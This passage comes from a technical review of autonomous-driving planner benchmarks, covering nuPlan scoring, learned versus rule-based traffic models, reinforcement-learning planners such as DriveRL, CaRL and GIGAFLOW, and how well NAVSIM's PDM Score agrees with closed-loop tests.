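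A planner can exploit this by cutting in only 10 m ahead of another car. A human driver who needs two seconds to react would hit it. The formula demands braking at 26 m/s², roughly three times what tyres can deliver on a dry road, and the simulated car will brake that hard unless the simulator caps it. The score does not record any of this, because the comfort term covers only the ego vehicle's own motion and the time-to-collision term ignores vehicles behind. Even a crash from behind does not count as the planner's fault. Training or tuning a planner on this score therefore does not discourage rude or dangerous cut-ins, as long as the ego vehicle is fully in the lane before any contact.

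### The 2023 challenge

Twenty-five teams took part in the 2023 nuPlan competition. The final grade was the average of one open-loop test and two closed-loop tests, so a winner had to both predict the human driver's path and drive well. The winning entry, which used a program called PDM-Closed to drive, scored 83 in open loop and 93 in each closed-loop test.

PDM-Closed contains no neural network. It finds the centre line of the lanes along its route and assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and heading. It then uses IDM to generate 15 candidate plans, one for each combination of five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each plan for four seconds with a copy of nuPlan's controller, scores it with a close copy of nuPlan's scoring method, and picks the one with the highest score. If even that plan would lead to a crash within two seconds, PDM-Closed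 brakes hard.

The winning team added a learned correction to the later part of each plan. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so a correction after that point raises the open-loop score and leaves the driving unchanged. That the trick worked is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. In the main paper, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, the same pattern appears on Val14:

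| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replay | Closed loop, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM used as the planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, the best predictor, is a small network that receives the route's centre line and the car's own recent motion, and no information about other road users. People mostly follow their lane at a steady speed, so a network can predict their driving well without knowing about the traffic, but it cannot drive that way. In one scene that Dauner and colleagues show, PDM-Open's small errors build up until it leaves the road. In the same scene, IDM used as a planner chooses a different lane from the human and scores poorly in open loop, but drives safely throughout. When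 Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

The closed-loop result is weaker evidence that rule-based planners drive better than neural networks. A planner that uses IDM has an advantage among IDM cars, as Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge. PDM-Closed also chooses its plans using a score very close to nuPlan's scoring metric. It never changes lanes, because nuPlan's rules often put a car between two lanes at fault in a collision.

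Copying the score explains only part of the rule-based advantage. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested a lattice planner, a textbook method that samples smooth paths around the route and picks the lowest-cost one that avoids a collision. The planner uses its own cost function, yet it came within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14. Look did tune that function against the official score on 84 training scenarios, so the score still had some influence.

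### Newer planners

By 2026, some but not all kinds of learned planner had overtaken PDM-Closed. *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compares its planner DriveRL with earlier ones. The table adds Look's lattice planner to that comparison. The two right-hand columns give results on Test14-hard, a smaller set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Hard, replay | Hard, IDM |
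|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules, 2023) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice (rules, 2026) | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Plan-R1 (imitation, then practice) | 89.0 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DriveRL (practice only) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Replay of the human driver | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |

The hard set is unfair to PDM-Closed. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that the set's makers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each type and kept the 20 on which it scored worst. This selection also affects averages that include the hard set. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents a new imitation planner that averages 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.49 for PDM-Closed. Based on its reported gains over Diffusion Planner, the new planner scores about 87.1 on Val14 with IDM cars, five points behind PDM-Closed. It is also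 slightly behind on the hard set with IDM cars, so its higher average must come from the replay tests.

The highest-scoring methods on Val14, by a clear margin, learned by practising in simulation. One of them, Xiaomi's DriveRL, starts from random settings and is not trained to copy human drivers. It receives the map and the exact positions of other road users, and chooses how to change the car's acceleration and steering. Its reward penalises crashes and leaving the road, gives a bonus for reaching a goal point, and adds a smaller amount for driving comfortably, staying central in the lane, keeping within the speed limit and staying clear of others. Training ran 196,608 simulated worlds at once, built from 922,703 recorded scenes, and took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Half the scenes used replayed traffic and half used IDM cars, the same two kinds of traffic as in the test.

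Before each decision, an extended version tries up to 64 possible actions in a short simulation and switches to a better one if the gain is large enough. This raised the average score over six settings from 93.01 to 93.57. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 94.19 on Val14 for another planner trained without human examples, compared with 92.28 for the best earlier imitation planner.

At this level, small differences between published scores are not reliable. *DriveZero* reports 93.12 on Val14 with IDM cars for CaRL, an earlier planner trained by practice, while *TerraZero* (2026) reports 90.60. This 2.5-point difference for the same planner is larger than DriveRL's lead of about half a point over GigaFlow, the best earlier planner in Xiaomi's table.

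### Scoring above the human driver

DriveRL scores 95.2 on Val14 with replayed traffic, and the human driver scores 93.5. This test should be easy for the human, because the other cars do exactly what they did during the real drive.

The recorded human driver loses points for several reasons. nuPlan gives the recorded path to its own controller, which sometimes drifts off it, instead of placing the ego vehicle directly on the path. *TerraZero* used a different controller and obtained 82.05 for the human driver against IDM cars, compared with Xiaomi's 80.32. People also speed, and Dauner and colleagues point out that a planner cannot both keep to the limit and match a speeding driver's progress.

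DriveRL scores higher than the replayed human on staying on the road (100 to 98), time to collision (96 to 94) and speed (98.8 to 97), using the human scores reported by Dauner and colleagues. The human leads on progress, by 99 to 96.3. Leaving the road zeroes a scenario, so the two-point difference in staying on the road could by itself account for DriveRL's overall lead. Some of that difference may come from drift in the simulator's controller rather than from the human's driving. DriveRL drives very well by nuPlan's rules, but its lead is not evidence that it is safer than the person in the recording, who drove the real route without that controller. Its collision sub-score of 98.75 is no better than the human's 99.

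Against IDM cars, the human's score falls to 80.3, and DriveRL's lead grows to 14 points. The human's drive is a replayed recording, so it does not respond when the car ahead behaves differently than it did in the original traffic. The lead is therefore very weak evidence of how DriveRL compares with a human driver.

The human recording also affects planners' nuPlan scores. If an IDM car ahead drives more slowly than the real one did, a planner cannot safely cover the human's distance, so its progress score falls. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that the parts of the score tied to the recording penalise planners that do not imitate it, however well they drive. Caution can also lower a planner's score. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports a planner that beat Diffusion Planner on collisions and time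 to collision against IDM cars on Val14, but scored 81.37 against Diffusion Planner's 82.70 because it made less progress.

Xiaomi's choices are perhaps the best evidence of what the score does not measure. Its engineers also trained a version of their planner by self-play, in which the same planner drives the ego vehicle and up to ten of the surrounding cars. Self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan, which they attribute to the IDM cars, since a benchmark with such traffic does not reward more natural interaction. They still trained with self-play for the small fleet they run in real traffic, because real drivers do not respond as replayed or rule-based cars do.

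## Replacing nuPlan's rule-based drivers with learned ones

In late 2025, two research teams repeated nuPlan's reactive test with the same scenes, planners and score, but replaced the IDM cars with cars moved by a model trained on recorded traffic. Their results conflict. Planners trained to imitate human drivers lost points in one team's traffic and mostly gained points in the other's. On the hardest scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat every imitation planner in one study and fell behind two of them in the other.

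### SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a model that predicts each car's next half-second of movement by choosing from a fixed set of short motions. They trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. Every 0.5 s during a test, the model receives the current scene and the previous second of movement, and the simulator carries out the most probable motion for each car. Because no motion is picked at random, a planner that makes the same decisions meets the same traffic every time.

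The half-second step gives SMART cars something like a reaction time. In the merge example, an IDM car brakes within a tenth of a second of the ego vehicle entering its lane. A SMART car that has just begun a motion finishes it before reacting, and a gap closing at 5 m/s can shrink by 2.5 m during that delay. But a SMART car also receives the positions of cars in neighbouring lanes, so it can start to slow down while the ego vehicle is still moving across.

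Hagedorn and colleagues ran 13 planners and the replayed human driver. The table shows seven of the planners.

| Planner | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM used as the planner (rules) | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and imitation) | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO (rules and imitation) | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
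| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL (practice in simulation) | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| Replay of the human driver | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

Nearly every score fell when learned drivers replaced the rule-based ones. On Val14, imitation planners lost 5.17 points on average, hybrid planners (which combine learning with rules) lost 3.25, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, the losses were 2.83, 4.75 and 4.5, in the same order. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that scores against the rule-based (IDM) drivers overstate how well imitation planners do in simple scenes and how well rule-based planners do in hard ones.

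The second half of that conclusion is weak because the study includes only two rule-based planners. PDM-Closed lost 2 points on the hard scenes, fewer than Diffusion Planner. The two planners' average loss of 4.5 points comes mostly from the plain IDM planner, which lost 7.

The planners' ranking hardly changed either. The four best planners in IDM traffic were also the four best in SMART traffic, on both sets of scenes. IDM traffic inflated the scores, but using it to choose among these planners would have led to much the same shortlist.

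### Scenes that became easier or harder

Scores changed more in some types of scene than on average. In Val14's lane-change scenes, 10 of the 13 planners scored higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars. Eight scored higher when starting a right turn, and eight when driving past a pick-up or drop-off area. The IDM planner, which ignores cars in the next lane, gained the most, scoring 9 points higher in lane changes and 12 points higher in pick-up areas.

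The largest losses came in scenes with little interaction. PlanTF lost 35 points when following another car in its lane, and PDM-Closed lost 14. Twelve of the 13 planners lost points while standing in traffic, typically about 10.

A possible reason is that each car takes its most probable motion. For a stopped car, the most probable motion over the next half-second is usually to stay stopped, so a simulated queue may be slow to move off. This is an inference, but it fits the progress scores, which were lower in SMART traffic for 11 of the 13 planners.

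*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for SPDM, a relative of PDM-Closed that can change lanes. On Val14, SPDM scored zero for lack of progress in 0.6% of scenes with IDM cars and 3.2% with SMART cars. The extra zeros could account for more than half of its overall loss of 4.2 points.

### Dense lane changes

The hardest tests used interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes that researchers altered by hand to include jaywalkers, badly parked vehicles and heavier traffic. *Driving is a Game* reports 80 scenes, while *G2DP* (2026) reports 335, so interPlan scores from different papers may not be comparable. Hagedorn and colleagues used 30 lane-change scenes, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic.

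| Planner | Light, IDM | Light, SMART | Medium, IDM | Medium, SMART | Dense, IDM | Dense, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM used as the planner | 63 | 59 | 62 | 58 | 63 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 46 |
| DTPP (rules and imitation) | 65 | 58 | 66 | 56 | 73 | 24 |
| PlanTF | 50 | 34 | 41 | 37 | 74 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 | 21 | 21 | 40 | 16 | 27 |
| CaRL | 63 | 69 | 38 | 49 | 66 | 29 |

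CaRL's score in dense traffic fell from 66 to 29, while PDM-Closed's fell from 62 to 46. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly outside the conditions they trained in, while rule-based planners decline more gradually. In one dense scene, CaRL suddenly changed lanes inside a junction and collided with a car controlled by SMART.

PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and with IDM cars it scores 61 or 62 whatever the traffic density. That is probably the score a planner gets on this test for driving safely in its lane without changing lanes. So rule-based planners' scores decline gradually partly because these planners never attempt the lane change, which is the difficult part of the test.

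Each density has only ten scenes, so one scene can move an average by up to 10 points, and CaRL's drop of 37 could come from as few as four scenes. Averaged over all 30 scenes, CaRL and PDM-Closed lost about the same amount, with CaRL falling from about 56 to 49 and PDM-Closed from about 62 to 54. Although the test was meant to measure lane changing, the plain IDM planner had the highest average of the 13 planners in SMART traffic, about 57.

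### Diffusion traffic in nuPlan-R

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, built the other version. Their traffic comes from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into paths for several cars at once. The model updates these paths ten times a second, but it controls only some of the cars. At each update, a formula scores every car near the ego vehicle:

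I = w_d × exp(−d / d₀) + w_v × |v_rel| / max|v_rel| + w_h × (1 − |cos Δθ|)

Here d is the car's distance from the ego vehicle, d₀ is a fixed distance, v_rel is the car's velocity relative to the ego vehicle, and Δθ is the difference in their headings. The three w's are weights. The k cars with the highest scores follow the diffusion model, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

The formula gives higher scores to crossing traffic and cars moving at a very different speed. A car in the next lane, moving in the same direction at the same speed, scores only for being close. At a busy junction, that car could score too low to be selected and so follow its recording, even though it would have to make room for a lane change.

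Peng and colleagues tested eight planners on Test14-hard and on Test14-random, an unselected set of scenes of the same 14 types. When diffusion cars replaced IDM cars on the hard set, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33. PlanTF's score rose from 60.34 to 73.41, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.83 to 75.70, the highest of the eight. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM traffic being simple, and that their benchmark shows the strengths of learned planners more fairly.

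Not every planner gained. RasterModel, a learned planner that works from an overhead image, lost points on both sets. On Test14-random, PDM-Closed lost only one point and stayed first with 90.62, ahead of Diffusion Planner's 88.46.

Peng and colleagues also report how often each planner avoided a score of zero, which a serious crash or leaving the road would cause. PDM-Closed did so in 80.9% of the hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%, but PDM-Closed scored below half on at least one main part of the grade much more often. PlanTF's lead therefore came from better driving in the scenes where both planners avoided a zero.

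### Why the two studies disagree

The best evidence comes from the replayed human driver, whose recorded path cannot adapt to the traffic. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the drop in this driver's Val14 score when IDM cars replace replayed ones. The overall score and its collision part both fall by 13.2 points, so collisions explain nearly all of the loss.

Among SMART cars, the human driver scores 76 on Val14. Among nuPlan-R's diffusion cars, the human scores 94.25 on Test14-random, compared with 75.86 among IDM cars. The choice of scenes cannot explain the gap between 76 and 94.25, because with IDM cars the human scores lower on Test14-random than on Val14, as listed in *Learning to Explain While Planning*. On Test14-hard, which both teams used, the human scores 64 with SMART cars and 85.85 with diffusion cars.

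The next table compares the hard-set scores and adds results from the non-reactive test. The planners' replay scores come from *Driving is a Game*, and the human's comes from Xiaomi's comparison in the previous section.

| Planner (Test14-hard) | Replay | Diffusion cars | IDM cars | SMART cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 86.0 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 64 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 63 |
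| PlanTF | 69.7 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66.0 | 67.4 | 76.1 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 67.3 | 75.2 | 74 |

The scores with diffusion cars are all within four points of the replay scores, while the scores with SMART cars are closer to the IDM scores. nuPlan-R ranks Diffusion Planner first and PlanTF second, as nuPlan's non-reactive test already did. The conflict between the studies therefore looks largely like the old difference between replayed and IDM traffic.

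Two features of nuPlan-R could keep its traffic close to the recording. Most of the cars may be replays, depending on k. The diffusion model also receives a goal for each car, and if those goals come from the recording, they would pull the remaining cars towards their recorded routes. Neither effect has been tested directly, but one of Peng's results is consistent with them. With Diffusion Planner driving, the ego vehicle's collision rate among nuPlan-R's cars (1.45%) was closer to its rate among replayed cars (1.53%) than to its rate among IDM cars (2.33%).

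Real traffic let the human driver through, so a good model of that traffic should usually do the same, even if this keeps it close to the recording. SMART traffic lets the human through less often than IDM traffic, which is a weakness. But replayed traffic also lets the human through, even though it cannot respond to anything. The human's score is therefore useful for detecting traffic that strays too far from the recording, but it doesn't measure how well the traffic would respond to a planner that chose differently from the human.

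SMART's low score here also conflicts with evidence that it is realistic. Hagedorn and colleagues report that, over eight seconds, SMART's paths differ from the recorded ones by 0.75 m on average, compared with 9.6 m for IDM. Cars that stayed within a metre of their recorded positions would rarely hit a replayed human. SMART cars probably drift further than that during a 15-second planner test, because small errors have longer to build up.

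The choice of scenes may exaggerate PDM-Closed's drop in nuPlan-R, because Test14-hard consists of scenes that it handled badly. On Val14, it scores about the same with replayed and IDM cars, but on Test14-hard it scores ten points lower with replayed cars than with IDM cars. This suggests that the scenes were selected using replayed traffic. If so, any traffic that resembles the recording will reproduce the failures that got those scenes selected.

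Jaeger and colleagues attribute the gains of imitation planners to their training. These planners learn from recordings of real traffic, so they adapt poorly to IDM cars and do better when traffic stays close to the recording. By this reasoning, they should also do well with SMART cars, which learned from recordings too, but they do not. The slow queues suggested above could be part of the reason.

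*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* offers another partial explanation for both studies' results. In it, engineers at the truck company Torc tested their planner on 150 scenes. The planner's compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the human's on 16 rules that make no reference to the recorded driver, but 10.1 points lower on the two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path. They argue that the more the traffic reacts, the harder it is to follow the recorded path, and the more such rules lower a planner's score. nuPlan's progress score is comparable to these rules, and it did fall with SMART cars.

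### Later use of learned traffic

*Driving is a Game* contains perhaps the clearest case of simulated traffic reversing a result. It introduces BIBeR, a planner that repeatedly adjusts its own plan and its predictions of other drivers' plans until the plans fit together. BIBeR can therefore predict that a driver will slow down to make room. SPDM, whose candidate plans BIBeR uses, instead assumes that all other cars will keep their speed and heading.

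On interPlan's lane-change scenes, SPDM outscored BIBeR 84.07 to 81.17 with IDM cars, but BIBeR led 70.03 to 63.40 with SMART cars. A planner that counts on cooperation, as BIBeR does, gains little among IDM cars, while SPDM's assumption about other cars describes them fairly well. The set has only 30 scenes, so BIBeR's lead in SMART traffic is equivalent to the full score on about two scenes. On Val14, SPDM led with both kinds of traffic.

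Distelzweig and Hagedorn worked together on the SMART study, so BIBeR's results are not independent support for SMART traffic. The two papers also report different scores for some planners. For DTPP on Test14-hard, Hagedorn and colleagues report 47 with both kinds of traffic, while *Driving is a Game* reports 63.66 with IDM cars and 54.65 with SMART cars. Using the figures from *Driving is a Game* would raise the average loss of hybrid planners on that set from 4.75 to about 7 points. Differences in how teams run the same planner can therefore affect its score more than the choice of traffic does.

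Hagedorn and colleagues proposed SMART traffic as nuPlan's new standard, and Peng and colleagues proposed their own, but much of the later work still uses IDM. *Mosaic* (2026), *DriveAnchor* (2026) and *ExecDiffuser* use IDM cars for their reactive tests. *ExecDiffuser* presents its larger gains in those tests as evidence about how the ego vehicle's plan affects later interactions. The gains are evidence of this for cars behind the ego vehicle in its own lane, but much less so for cars beside it.

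*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tests planners on Test14-hard with one learned traffic model, first in its normal form and then with up to two cars at a time trying to cause trouble. The scenes and the underlying traffic model stay the same, so any change in a planner's score comes from the hostile cars.

### Training and testing with the same traffic

CaRL practised in nuPlan with IDM cars, and the standard test uses IDM cars too. Jaeger and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the reward is

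r = RC × Π p − T

where RC is the share of the route that the car completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. A crash ends the run and, through T, costs one extra point. nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, so CaRL also earned a small bonus for each step it survived.

CaRL scored 90.6 on Val14 with IDM cars after 500 million training steps and 93.1 after a billion. The two published scores that seemed contradictory in the previous section therefore probably belong to different versions of CaRL.

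If CaRL had learned to exploit IDM cars, it should lose more than other planners when SMART cars replace them. It did not on the standard sets, where it lost 3 points on each of Val14 and Test14-hard and stayed in first place on both. Hagedorn and colleagues interpret its fall from 66 to 29 in dense lane changes as a sign that it depends on IDM cars. But several planners that learned by imitation, without practising among IDM cars, fell as far or further. DTPP dropped from 73 to 24, and two others from 61 to 0. The dense scenes were much harder with SMART cars for nearly every planner, so CaRL's fall cannot be attributed to its training.

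Better evidence of the problem comes from Waymax, a fast object-level simulator built on Waymo's recordings. Gulino and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, reported that planners trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated agents. Such planners learn what works against those particular drivers, and some of it fails against other drivers.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by testing the same planners against eight kinds of traffic. The scenes come from Waymo's recordings, including 1,000 picked for heavy interaction. One planner had trained by self-play, with copies of itself driving all the other cars. The table gives scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes.

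| Planner | IDM cars | SMART cars | Replayed cars | Self-play cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 29.2 |
| SMART used as the planner | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 33.8 |
| Self-play planner | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 59.5 |

The self-play planner scored 14.4 points higher among self-play cars than among IDM cars. Part of that gain is because self-play cars are easier to drive among, since PDM-Closed gained 5.1 points from the same change and SMART gained 5.7. The remaining nine points or so come from meeting familiar opponents.

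More training did not steadily reduce the self-play planner's at-fault collision rate among IDM cars. Over 100 billion training steps, its rate among other self-play agents fell almost to zero, while its rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times higher.

The choice of traffic also changed the ranking. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed beat the self-play planner by 63.9 to 58.1 among IDM cars, but the self-play planner won by 52.3 to 47.7 among cars set to drive cautiously. The benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

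### GIGAFLOW

GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, is the main counter-example. It also learned by self-play, without recordings of human drivers, yet it did well among cars it had not trained with. On Val14 with IDM cars, it scored 93.8, compared with 93.1 for the better version of CaRL, which had trained with IDM cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists its Driving Scores on three older CARLA benchmarks as 93, 99 and 92. In Waymax, where IDM controlled the other cars, GIGAFLOW collided in 0.43% of scenes.

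The planner's training differed from ordinary self-play mainly in the variety of drivers it practised with. Each car in training received its own randomly chosen reward weights and could take them into account when driving. For some cars, avoiding collisions outweighed everything else, while for others, other goals had more weight. The planner therefore had to cope with many driving styles, even though one network controlled all the cars. Distelzweig and colleagues call this remedy highly effective, but note that it took ten days of training and 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

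GIGAFLOW's results are strong evidence that a planner trained in one simulator can do well in another, but weaker evidence of how it would do in human traffic, because rules moved the background cars in all three simulators. The Waymax result has a further weakness, as Jaeger and colleagues point out: the public Waymo data lack the planned route, so GIGAFLOW received a route based on the human's own path, which reveals the lane the human chose. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained only to maximise a reward can behave unlike people and may fail to coordinate with them safely.

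Sisask and colleagues, who want to run such a planner on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, found an example of this. They trained a similar system on a map of the city, with a network about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. Its Driving Scores in CARLA were far lower than GIGAFLOW's, between 17 and 30, mostly because of how it handled red lights, stop signs and routes. The better of their two models was close to GIGAFLOW on collisions with other vehicles.

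They then built 63 scenes in which two cars, both driven by the planner, approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and one behind a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way lines changed the cars' behaviour in only one scene. The planner had its own way of deciding who goes first, which worked because both cars followed it.

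In CARLA, where the other cars run on different software, the planner sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle when another car was oncoming. Both cars braked, and then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other drivers' cooperation as a likely cause of their planner's failures. This problem could not have shown up in the 63 junction scenes, because the other driver was always a copy of the planner.

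## NAVSIM: ranking planners without reacting traffic

Both attempts to give nuPlan better simulated drivers left doubts about how those drivers behaved. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on the same recordings, does not simulate drivers' reactions. The planner produces a single four-second plan from real camera images, and NAVSIM scores the plan against traffic that repeats its recorded movements. The argument for this method is that it takes little computation, is repeatable, and ranks planners much as closed-loop tests do.

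### One plan from real images

A closed-loop test of a camera-based planner needs a new image every time the ego vehicle moves. If the vehicle leaves the path the human driver took, no recorded image exists and a simulator has to generate one. NAVSIM's developers judged that the available tools did this poorly, so their benchmark calls the planner only once per scene, while the ego vehicle is still where the human driver was (*NAVSIM*, 2024).

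The planner receives images from up to eight cameras, lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight on or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds, which it cannot revise during that time. A controller then drives a simple model of the car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, on an overhead map where the other road users follow their recorded paths.

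Most recorded driving is too easy to separate good planners from bad ones. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100, and the human driver scores 91. The developers removed scenes in which the constant-speed car scored above 80 and scenes in which the human scored below 80. On the roughly 12,000 test scenes that remain, the constant-speed car scores about 21 and the human about 95. A small network that receives only the car's own motion and the driving instruction scores 65.6, while the first camera-based planners scored about 84. In the older open-loop test, a similar network matched the best systems.

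### The PDM Score

The grade takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, the approach behind PDM-Closed. For one scene it is

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP, ego progress, is the distance the ego vehicle covers as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely have covered, capped at 1. TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a set threshold, and C is 0 if the ride is too rough.

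Suppose a planner turns right smoothly, hits nothing, and covers 24 m where PDM-Closed could have covered 30 m. Its EP is 0.8 and its score is (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917, usually written as 91.7. If it also passes too close to another car and fails the time-to-collision check, the score falls to (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.50. If it cuts the corner and mounts the pavement, the score is 0.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting a planner's average sub-scores into this formula. UniAD's published averages are 97.8 for NC, 91.9 for DAC, 78.8 for EP, 92.9 for TTC and 100 for comfort. The formula gives 79.3 for these averages, but UniAD's actual score is 83.4. A plan that leaves the road often fails on progress or time to collision too. The actual score counts that scene as one zero, while the formula applied to averages deducts points for each fault separately.

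As in nuPlan, collisions from behind do not count, so a planner gains little from sensing what is behind the car. The developers suspect this is why a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8, almost the same as the 84.0 of a related model that also used lidar.

### Version 2: a second plan from nearby

The first version of NAVSIM does not test whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to test this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, and the result became NAVSIM version 2.

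Before testing any planner, they reconstruct each scene in 3D from the recorded images. They then draw the camera views from a grid of positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The positions are 0.5 m apart across the road, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along it. The planner first plans from the real images, as before. It then plans again from each prepared view, and the views closest to where its first plan ended count most:

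w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2σ²))

final score = s₁ × Σ (w_i × s_i) / Σ w_i

Here s₁ is the score of the first plan, s_i is the score from view i, d_i is the distance between that view and the end of the first plan, and σ² is 0.1.

Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.2 m from one view and 0.3 m from another, with no other view near enough to matter. With distances in metres, the weights are 0.82 and 0.64. If the planner scores 1.0 from the nearer view and 0.5 from the other, the second-stage score is their weighted average, 0.78, and the final score is 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.70.

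Version 2 also uses IDM to control other vehicles, while pedestrians, cyclists and other non-vehicles still replay their recordings. These vehicles can brake for the ego vehicle, but the planner still cannot respond to them until its four-second plan ends. The extended score adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

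The second stage is much harder than the first. Cao and colleagues tested a camera planner called LTF, which scored 62.3 on the original images, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views and 44.2 on the shifted views. Rendering lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop came from starting in a place where a human driver would not have been.

Scores labelled "NAVSIM v2" are not always comparable, because some papers use the extended score without the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage. The planner DrivoR has a published version 2 score of 90.1 but scored 54.5 on navhard, the official two-stage test. PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions instead of images, led navhard in March 2026 with 56.6.

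### Agreement with nuPlan

*NAVSIM* compares the PDM Score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners, many of them variants of the same few designs. For every type of planner, the PDM Score tracked the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. In most of these comparisons, the other cars in nuPlan replayed their recorded motion, but switching to IDM cars made little difference.

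Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison for version 2 with 83 planners and eight-second closed-loop drives. The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single plan. The two-stage score therefore accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and the single plan for about 70%. Version 2 called the planner 13 times per scene on average, compared with 80 times for the closed-loop drive. With only a quarter of the prepared views, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

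These are strong correlations, but the comparison favours NAVSIM. The two scores share most of their formula, and the planners ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to PDM-Closed, both of which make a high correlation easier to get. The planners also received exact object positions, because nuPlan cannot supply camera images for a closed-loop drive, so the result doesn't show how well NAVSIM ranks the camera-based systems it was built for. Agreement with nuPlan is also weak evidence about negotiation, because nuPlan's IDM cars ignore the next lane.

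### Agreement with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with Driving Score, as described in the first section. They also tested the PDM Score, using the eight camera-based planners they found with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDM Score | NC | EP | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
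| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the main NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores is 0.90, much higher than the correlation for displacement error. Only three of the 28 pairs of planners change order, and two of those pairs include SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive.

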